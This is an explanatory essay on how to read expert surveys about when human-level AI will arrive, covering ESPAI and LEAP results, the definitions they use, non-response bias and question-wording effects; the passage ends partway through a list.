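# Expert Opinion as Evidence About AI Timelines

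## What is an AI timeline forecast, and what can an expert add to it?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will first reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do every kind of work that people do. Governments use these forecasts to judge how soon they need safeguards, and companies and researchers use them to plan. The distance to human-level AI can't be measured directly, so many forecasters ask the people who build AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported one of the earlier polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Some people at the time expected machines to match human ability within a few decades, while others dismissed the idea as science fiction, and the two philosophers wanted to know what experts believed. The longest-running survey is now the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016,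 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who publish at top AI venues. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, the last of these reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

### Reading a timeline

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance of AI reaching some defined level by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2035 and a 90% chance by the end of 2070. Plotting these points with years along the bottom and probability up the side, then joining them with a smooth line, gives a cumulative distribution, which shows the probability that the event has happened by the end of each year. The curve can never fall, since anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2036. The year in which it reaches 50%, here 2035, is the median date.

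Subtracting the probability for one date from the probability for a later date gives the chance that the event falls between them. The researcher puts 40% on the seven years from 2029 to 2035, or nearly 6 percentage points a year. Another 40% is spread over the thirty-five years from 2036 to 2070, or just over 1 percentage point a year. The last 10% covers everything after 2070, including the possibility that the event never happens.

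The researcher gave even odds that 2035 would end without such an AI, so that outcome would not refute the forecast. It would eliminate the 50 percentage points assigned to arrival by 2035. Of the remaining 50 points, 40 are assigned to 2036 through 2070, so without other news, the researcher should then put the chance of arrival by 2070 at 40/50, or 80%.

When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, as this one does, the most likely single year usually comes before the median. To prevent misunderstandings about this difference, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. The note explains that 2027 was their most likely year when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later. A reader who took the year in the title for a median would have thought them more confident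 of an early date than they were.

Real forecasts often need some arithmetic before they form a single curve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). In spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert answered 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen *if* it happened, and the experts' answers came to a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

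It would be easy to report 2050 as the experts' median date. But those later figures assume arrival before 2100, which the experts thought only 80% likely, so each one needs multiplying by 0.8. The result is a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the curve crosses 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The multiplication is approximate, since the person with the middle answer to one question need not have the middle answer to the other.)

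### Which event, and does anyone have to use it?

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster specifies the event. ESPAI asks about two events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines working without human help can outperform people at every task and cost less. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when, whatever the occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better than people and for less money. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Since an occupation is largely a set of tasks, FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon after, yet respondents date the two about 70 years apart.

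Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the looser and more popular term, for AI that matches or beats humans across most cognitive work. Its definitions vary a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists several. One, from OpenAI's charter, refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify what counts as "most". Another scores AI as a percentage by comparing it with a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition. The LEAP definition is unusually exact, and comparing it with the HLMI and FAOL definitions shows how much can differ between forecasts that a newspaper might report as the same thing.

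| Term | Ability required | Cost condition | What counts as arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | None | A system can do it |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | It is feasible |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Machines could be built to do it |
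| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | At most five times the cost of human labor | A commercial system does it, and most panelists agree |

If robots cannot fix boilers, HLMI as ESPAI defines it has not arrived, but AGI as LEAP defines it could have. LEAP's definition is also less strict about cost.

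The last column matters most for anyone making plans. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". For the survey's narrower milestones, they defined feasible as meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to, regardless of whether any lab would choose to or anyone would buy the result. This instruction is easy to overlook when summarizing the survey. For example, Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey question requires only that the machines *could* be built.

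Sarma and colleagues usefully separate three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into products and workflows, and later it affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. Productivity gains from electrification in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, but the gap between the first two stages can be short. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. AI researchers mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

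LEAP requires a commercially available system. This requirement falls between the first stage and the second, and it could delay LEAP's date for reasons unrelated to ability. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public sight. If they are right, a system could pass the ability test in a laboratory some time before it met the panel's definition of AGI.

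### The forms in which experts give their views

Few experts volunteer a full distribution. Survey respondents come closest to giving one, because they are asked for dates with probabilities. Each ESPAI respondent who dates a milestone gives three pairs of a year and a probability, much like the invented researcher above. To turn three points into a forecast, someone must fill in the rest of the curve, including the part beyond the last point, where the expert gave no answer.

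Other experts have an impression of how fast their area is progressing. They may feel that it has sped up since they entered it, or that it has come a third of the way to human performance in ten years. To get a date from this, a forecaster must define the end point, estimate how much progress remains and make an assumption about whether the pace will hold.

Most of what experts say in public is less precise than either. Sarma and colleagues quote Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, who said in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade" and added that the distribution has a long tail. They also quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote the same year that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". To turn such a statement into a numerical forecast, the forecaster must supply a probability for the words, a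 year for the vague period and a definition of the event. LeCun's phrase might describe a median or only the earliest date worth considering. Amodei gave the early edge of a distribution but not its middle, so it would be wrong to record 2026 as his forecast.

Some qualitative views are useful even though they include no timing. Seventeen of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps programmers, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole research cycles without people. One said that a model that is really good at coding is almost already very good at machine-learning research. A forecaster cannot get a date from that remark, but can use it as a claim about the order of events and the size of one gap, and as a guide to which evidence to watch.

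### What building AI teaches about its future

The case for asking AI researchers is that they know the methods, know which problems have resisted effort and which merely lacked attention, and have seen earlier predictions in their own area come true or fail. Grace and colleagues argue that these experts can guess better than most because they know the technology and how it has developed so far. Researchers may also know of bottlenecks that an outsider would miss. In ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers mentioned the scarcity of computing power inside AI companies, where every chip that serves customers is unavailable for research.

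An expert's strongest advantage may be knowledge of unpublished results, and events in late 2026 came close to testing its value. In November METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, used access to internal data to estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who forecast AI progress professionally, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this meant a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They moved their forecasts sharply earlier and named the METR report as the biggest single reason. Davidson (2026), who has long modeled how AI might speed up AI research, wrote in *Updates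 from METR report* that the effect was already much larger than he had realized.

So specialists outside the company had been badly wrong even about the present. They still lack some of the information because Anthropic redacted part of the report, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But the episode supports relying on expert forecasts less than it first seems to, because Lifland and colleagues were responding to an outside evaluator's measurement and did the forecasting themselves. Not every expert has such knowledge, either. Researchers qualify for ESPAI by publishing a paper at a leading conference, which doesn't give them access to any company's unpublished work.

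Turning knowledge into good probabilities is a separate skill. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's course. Only 7.6% said that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. A specialist in computer vision may know a great deal about image models but never have considered when AI could do the work of surgeons or truck drivers.

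Part of forecasting skill is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, but the first arrival of AGI will provide only one. As Sarma and colleagues note, nobody can have a track record on that question. The nearest substitute is an expert's record on smaller questions about AI. Skilled forecasters who lack knowledge of the field are not obviously more reliable than AI experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts had.

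Researchers' knowledge mainly helps with what forecasters call the inside view, a forecast reasoned from the details and mechanisms of the case at hand. For example, a researcher might predict that a new training method will fix AI's poor memory within two years. An outside view starts from how similar cases turned out, or from a long-run trend, and largely ignores what makes this case special. A forecaster taking this view would ask how often such promised fixes have arrived on time, and would need a good historical record more than a background in machine learning.

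Technical knowledge helps even less when a forecast depends on money, law or politics. Adoption clearly depends on these, since it may have to wait for factories, regulators and firms willing to reorganize. Feasibility does too, because someone has to pay for the research and governments have to allow it. Forecasters often exclude these factors by assumption. Grace and colleagues asked for HLMI dates assuming that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their new forecasts.

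To turn a forecast that assumes no slowdown in AI into a forecast for the actual world, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2028 if nobody slows AI down, and 10% if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. The 25% depends on what governments and companies will do, which an AI researcher may be no better at predicting than a well-informed diplomat.

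Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, accepts most of these limits. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and says a trustworthy quantitative model would be better where one exists. She defends asking experts anyway because policy already rests on guesses about the future. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is guessing how the technology will turn out, even if no one writes down the odds. Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people will often be better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding.

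## What dates do experts give, and does it depend on who is asked?

Large surveys of AI researchers put the median date for human-level AI around the middle of the century. Smaller groups, many of them close to the AI companies or the AI safety movement, say 2030 or sooner. The gap comes partly from who answered, and partly from when they answered and what event they had in mind.

### Researchers who publish

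The organizers of early polls chose whom to ask. Müller and Bostrom ran their questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 by invitation only, and warned that they would disregard answers from anyone else. They also asked about a less demanding AI milestone than later surveys did, so their dates aren't directly comparable with ESPAI's.

For ESPAI, AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from a fixed list of publication venues. In 2016 and 2022 the list consisted of two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 352 respondents in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061, and the 738 respondents in 2022 gave 2060. The first announcement of the 2022 results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022), made the change sound larger. It used a preliminary date of 2059 and reported that the timeline had become about eight years shorter, because the wait had fallen from 45 years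 to 37. Six of those eight years were the time between the two surveys, and the forecast date had moved only two years earlier.

The date did move in 2023. AI Impacts added four venues (the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR) and wrote to around 20,000 researchers. It heard back from 2,778, a response rate of 15%. To fit more questions in, it gave most of them to a random share of respondents, and 1,714 people dated HLMI. Combined, their answers came to a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, against 2029 and 2060 the year before. (The 774 people who dated FAOL instead arrived at 2116.)

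Respondents from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the two old ones, so the larger sample doesn't explain the thirteen-year shift. Grace and colleagues also checked that the shift was too large to be due to chance. They note that the 2023 survey followed an eventful year that included the launch of ChatGPT, which is the obvious candidate for the cause.

Dates for nearer milestones moved much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 narrow tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and their median dates moved one year earlier on average. Eleven of the 32 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that go back to 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys than in the first. Some of this contrast arises because a task expected in six years can't move thirteen years earlier. Still, it suggests that respondents didn't derive their HLMI dates from their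 views about particular abilities.

The year 2047 comes from averaging the respondents' curves, which range very widely, so it is also not a consensus. The published confidence band around the average is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 only because more people answered, which let AI Impacts estimate the average more precisely. Researchers disagree about as much as they did in 2022.

When a forecast is reported as a single year, it is easy to forget that forecasters also gave some chance to earlier dates. In November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. This is compatible with the 2023 survey, in which researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2027, even though the same forecast implied that this would probably not happen before 2047.

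AI Impacts called its report on the 2024 round "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so opinion seems to have kept moving toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless still cited 2047 in early 2026 as the figure from the latest large survey of experts, alongside prediction markets and models of computing power whose central estimates fell in the 2030s. The surveyed researchers gave their answers in October 2023, so the figure is now three years old, and it came from a field whose estimate had just moved by thirteen years in little more than one year.

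### The 85% who did not answer

If only 15% of researchers reply to a survey, the average of their answers may be misleading because the other 85% may hold different views. This error is called non-response bias. The average date for everyone invited equals the respondents' average plus 0.85 times the gap between the two groups' averages. For example, if the non-respondents' average date for HLMI would be ten years later than the respondents', the average for everyone invited is 8.5 years later than the published one. If the two groups' averages are the same, a low response rate doesn't bias the result.

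Critics of ESPAI have mostly attacked its extinction-risk figures rather than its dates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way AI Impacts frames its risk questions, and linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A related concern is that researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to take part. If they also expect AI sooner, the survey's dates would be too early.

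AI Impacts has a fair amount of evidence against a large bias. Its 15% response rate is ordinary for this kind of survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, but based on that analysis it expected only about 10% for surveys that invite more than 20,000 people. A similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance, paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. Reminders matter because they bring in people who weren't eager at first, and in 2022 they roughly doubled the response rate, from 8 or 9% to about 17%.

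Of the people who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey, 95% reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. So researchers can't have left in large numbers when they came to a question they thought silly. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions answered none of them, but they could see only the first three pages.

The invitation was deliberately vague, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. This should have kept researchers worried about risk from being especially likely to respond. It guards well against selection bias in the extinction figures, but less well in the dates. Researchers could still tell roughly what the timeline questions would be about, and those who find human-level AI too remote to discuss may not have wanted to spend 15 minutes on it, even for $50.

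AI Impacts also looked up the demographic details of many non-respondents. Women replied at about 66% of the usual rate, but only around one in ten people invited were women, so they made up perhaps 6.6% of respondents instead of 10%. Even if women dated HLMI ten years later than men, correcting for this would move the average by only about four months. People whose first degree was from Asia replied at 84% of the usual rate. They expect HLMI earlier than other respondents, and significantly earlier than people who studied in North America, in each of the first three rounds. Correcting for their lower response rate would therefore make the survey's date earlier, which is the opposite of what critics suspect.

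Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the whole group. This makes it very hard to attribute the 5% to activists. But the comparison covers only risk, so it doesn't show that people with little interest in the subject would also have said 2047.

Some researchers refuse to take part on principle, for example because they think such surveys draw attention to the wrong problems. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that these researchers might be a tenth of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thinks the true share is probably lower. A tenth of the 85% who didn't respond is 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all date HLMI thirty years later than the rest, including them would move the average later by about two and a half years, which is noticeable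 but wouldn't change the 2047 forecast substantially.

None of this can exclude a difference between people who look alike on paper. Two people with the same degree and the same sort of job may differ only in that one finds the future of AI fascinating and the other finds it tiresome, and a demographic comparison would miss that. AI Impacts mentions that one way to find out would be to pay some people far more than $50 and see whether the reluctant ones answer differently. Until someone does this, the case that the bias in the dates is small rests on the lack of any sign of a large one. Arithmetically, the gap would also have to be big, because pushing the true average from 2047 to 2060 would require the people who didn't reply to average about fifteen years later than those who did.

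Even if everyone invited had responded, the survey would have left out researchers who had not published at the chosen venues in the previous year. Many people inside AI companies now work on systems their employers don't describe in papers.

### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys a standing panel every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts include computer scientists, economists, technologists, policy researchers and industry leaders, so "expert" covers more professions here than in ESPAI.

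Changes of opinion are easier to interpret when a survey questions the same people each time. In the eighth wave of its survey, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier, about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, and three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. These changes are small, but they can't be due to a change in who replied. However, people willing to fill in surveys month after month may not be typical.

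LEAP's AGI forecast from the same wave works out at 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, after allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If the probability rises at a steady rate between those dates, it reaches 50% in about 2057, which is the overall median. The true median is probably a little earlier, since the experts' curve rises more slowly as time goes on.

Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, but their median date, assuming it arrives by then, was 2047. That implies a 40% chance by 2047. If their later dates are spread out like the experts', their overall median is around 2054.

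All of this treats the median answers as if one person had given them, which can give the wrong result. Suppose three panelists are asked for the chance of AGI this century and, if it does come this century, the chance that it comes by 2050. The first answers 50% and 50%, the second 80% and 90%, and the third 95% and 30%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 72% and 28.5%, so the median is 28.5%. If the same second answers came from different panelists, so that the pairs were 50% and 90%, 80% and 30%, and 95% and 50%, the median would be 45%.

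The shortcut is exact if the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, so that those surest AGI will come also expect it soonest. The two orders seem likely to roughly match, so 40% is a reasonable estimate. The institute could find the exact figure by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

The superforecasters, generalists who are often thought of as cautious, also gave an earlier date than the experts for a much nearer event. The institute asked when an AI would first succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

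### Groups with shorter dates

A more enthusiastic group of forecasters, surveyed about how AI would progress during 2025, gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organization Epoch AI, reports that 90% of them expected HLMI by 2040. It describes the respondents, with a warning that it is oversimplifying, as junior AI professionals of a sort common in the AI safety community.

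Some safety organizations decline to name a year. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects smarter-than-human AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it this decade. *The Problem* (2024) says that MIRI's staff are uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. This puts most of the probability before the mid-2040s but doesn't specify which years before then are most likely.

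In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the team member with the earliest dates had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

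*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, reports that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the leading labs are very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Unlike a survey, a list of signatures doesn't show how many colleagues read the statement and disagreed, and many people could sign it without having any date in mind.

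| Group | When they answered | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI on sale that beats top professionals at non-physical work, and most panelists agree | 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | 40% by 2047 |
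| Survey forecasters (AI Futures Project) | 2025 | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | Median of 2030 |
| MIRI | 2024 | AI more capable than any human | Possible in a year or two, a mild surprise if two decades away |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that replaces a company's human researchers | Probably in 2027 |

### Where the differences come from

The simplest explanation is that the groups were asked at different times, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap between the LEAP experts and the survey forecasters. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts a lot in three months, so a gap between a forecast from October 2023 and one from November 2026 may partly reflect the date as well as the group. But the LEAP experts answered in spring 2026, when AI was far more capable than in 2023, and they still didn't expect even odds until after mid-century. The survey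 forecasters had said 2030 a year or so earlier.

Self-selection probably explains much of the difference between groups. People who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely to take jobs in AI safety and to answer a forecasting survey. The survey forecasters do seem to differ from AI researchers in general. Three-quarters of them put the chance that HLMI leads to something as bad as human extinction above 10%. In ESPAI's 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave outcomes that bad at least a 10% chance.

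An audience can differ from the profession by much more than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard, which adapted a question from ESPAI about the probability that AI causes human extinction or something close to it. Before the event, the median answer fell in the range from 40 to 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in ESPAI. Self-selection may explain some of the difference, but the audience also chose from ranges instead of writing a number, saw slightly different wording and answered more than two years later. The question was also about risk, not dates. Still, a roughly tenfold difference is a reason not to treat people who choose to attend such an event as representative of any wider group.

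Money and reputation could also lead experts to give different dates. A chief executive can attract investors and engineers by saying that powerful AI is near. Dario Amodei acknowledged a version of this problem in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024). Explaining why Anthropic says little about AI's benefits, he worried about sounding like a propagandist and about "talking your book", a finance phrase for promoting what one has already invested in. The people with the most to gain are also the most prominent. Tech Brew (2025) quotes researchers who ran another survey of the field and complained that a few powerful people, some of them heads of AI companies, drown out a wide range of views.

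Not all incentives favor early dates, though. An academic who predicts AGI for 2028 risks looking foolish in 2029, and can avoid that risk for the rest of their career by predicting 2060. A safety organization, on the other hand, may find it easier to raise funds for an urgent danger than for a distant one. But commercial interest is a poor explanation of MIRI's short dates, because MIRI wants the companies to fail at what they are trying to build. Nor does it fit the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to help develop ways of slowing their own industry's progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. If enthusiasm for AI produced early dates, people who give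 them ought to be keener on speed than this. Todd also found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

In their interviews, Field and colleagues found that university researchers were more skeptical than researchers at leading AI companies that automated research would cause explosive growth. The explanation most favorable to the company researchers is that they know more because they see unreleased systems. But the same divide would appear if people who believe in fast progress tend to join AI companies, or if working at one makes that belief more appealing. Twenty-five interviews aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

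If insiders have earlier dates because of what they know, outsiders who learn the same facts should move toward those dates. Lifland and colleagues did so after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress, which is some evidence that inside knowledge explains the gap. Inside knowledge is less useful for explaining differences between the other groups. Superforecasters have no special access to AI companies, yet their dates are slightly earlier than the LEAP experts'. Access doesn't seem to let insiders predict progress reliably either. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* after a decade of work in AI, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months in recent years, however often she updated her predictions.

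Differences in definition explain some gaps between the dates and widen others. The survey forecasters' HLMI should come sooner than ESPAI's because it covers only cognitive tasks, while ESPAI's also includes physical ones such as plumbing and surgery. Lifland and colleagues' event requires only that AI be superb at AI research. Someone could accept their date of 2027 for that and still expect AI to take until 2047 to do every task, if they think robots and factories will need twenty years to catch up.

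LEAP's median date is about ten years later than ESPAI's, although there are two reasons to expect it to be earlier. LEAP's AGI is a lower bar than HLMI in both ability and cost, and the LEAP experts answered two and a half years later, after a period of rapid progress. The panel's economists and policy researchers may be more cautious than people who build AI. LEAP's definition also requires a product on the market and a majority verdict from its panelists, while ESPAI's HLMI question sets aside adoption and major disruptions to science. The surveys also combine answers differently: ESPAI averages curves, while LEAP takes the median panelist. Any of these differences could account for several years, so we can't tell how much later economists expect human-level AI than AI researchers do until both groups answer the same question.

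## How far does the wording of a question change the answer?

The wording of a question can move experts' median date by decades. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" but 2116 for "full automation of labor". AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap.

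### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) in much the same way, except that HLMI concerns tasks and FAOL concerns occupations. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations, cutting and stitching. If machines could do all of these better and for less money than people, it is hard to see why automating the surgeon's job would take another 69 years.

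The gap appeared in other rounds too, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. Bouchard, who criticized a different survey in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), attributed the 69-year gap essentially to swapping "tasks" for "occupations". That is nearly right, but the questions also differed in two other ways.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
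| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | The same |
| Adoption | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Assumption about science | It continues without major negative disruption | None |
| Questions just before | None about particular occupations | Dates for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, then for a job likely to be among the last |
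| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

The assumption about science could account for only a small part of the gap. In the published curves, FAOL has a 20% chance by 2051, when HLMI is already above 50%. Suppose respondents thought of the two as the same event, and the FAOL group gave lower odds only because it allowed for wars and other disasters. To bring 50% down to 20%, that group would need to see at least a 60% chance of a disaster that prevented that event by 2051. Few AI researchers can think such a disaster is that likely.

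The earlier questions are a more plausible cause. Just before dating FAOL, respondents had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and say when machines could do it. Someone who had just written 2100 for that job could hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. The HLMI group had no such prompt, and many may have pictured typical tasks rather than the hardest ones. If so, the later FAOL date is in one respect the more careful answer, because "every" includes the hardest case. But dwelling on one very difficult job could also make people too pessimistic about the rest. AI Impacts could test whether the earlier questions cause the gap by also asking them before the HLMI question.

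Some respondents may also think that an occupation is more than the sum of its tasks, since someone has to coordinate the work and take responsibility for it. A LEAP report author, replying to Bouchard, said that people could reasonably dispute whether the two are equivalent. Others may have considered adoption despite the instruction not to, because the word "occupation" brings to mind people losing their jobs. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in their professional review, so a researcher hurrying through a 15-minute survey could make it too. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what causes the gap.

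### A year or a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half see three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimate the probability that the event will have happened by then. Anyone with a definite cumulative distribution in mind could use it to answer either version. Since AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, the two groups' answers should give roughly the same curve.

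They describe very different ones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from 2023 as respondents typed them, before anyone fitted curves to them:

| Event | Respondents who filled in years | Respondents who filled in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
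| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Respondents who filled in years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, or by 2043. Those who filled in probabilities gave it only a 30% chance by 2043 and didn't reach 50% until 2063, twice as long a wait. Grace and colleagues found the same twofold difference after fitting curves to the answers, with a wait of 17 years for one half of the respondents and 34 for the other. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two halves, so it lies between their dates.

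Asking for a year instead of a probability changes the answer even for an ordinary job, which is less vague than a concept like HLMI. When respondents gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, about 85% of them answered 2043 or earlier. When others gave a probability for 2043, their median answer was 50%. If the wording made no difference, only about half of the first group would have answered 2043 or earlier, so sharper definitions alone won't solve the problem.

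The cause is unclear. One possibility is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% only makes sense if the event will happen. A respondent who doubts this can only enter a very large number. Some did, which raised the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI to about 457,000 years. Most people probably enter a more ordinary number and so sound more confident than they are. Another possibility is that people shown 10, 20 and 40 years start with a low probability and raise it in modest steps. The comparison doesn't show which half of the respondents is closer to the truth.

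The two wording effects compound. From the same survey, a journalist could report that AI researchers see a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at all work within 20 years, or a 10% chance within 50 years.

Comparisons over time are more reliable, provided the wording stays the same. The 2022 sample expected HLMI in 37 years, and in 2023 even the half of the sample that gave the longer estimate expected it in 34. But sometimes the wording also affects the direction of change. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later.

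### A vote share reported as a probability

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, a wording problem affected both how panelists answered a question and how the organizers reported the result. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, published with the results in November, presented this predicted share of the panel as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

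Bouchard objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning, which might well be 90%. The pseudonymous blogger titotal then took the matter up with the institute, and showed that its report had mixed up three questions:

1. What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
2. What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
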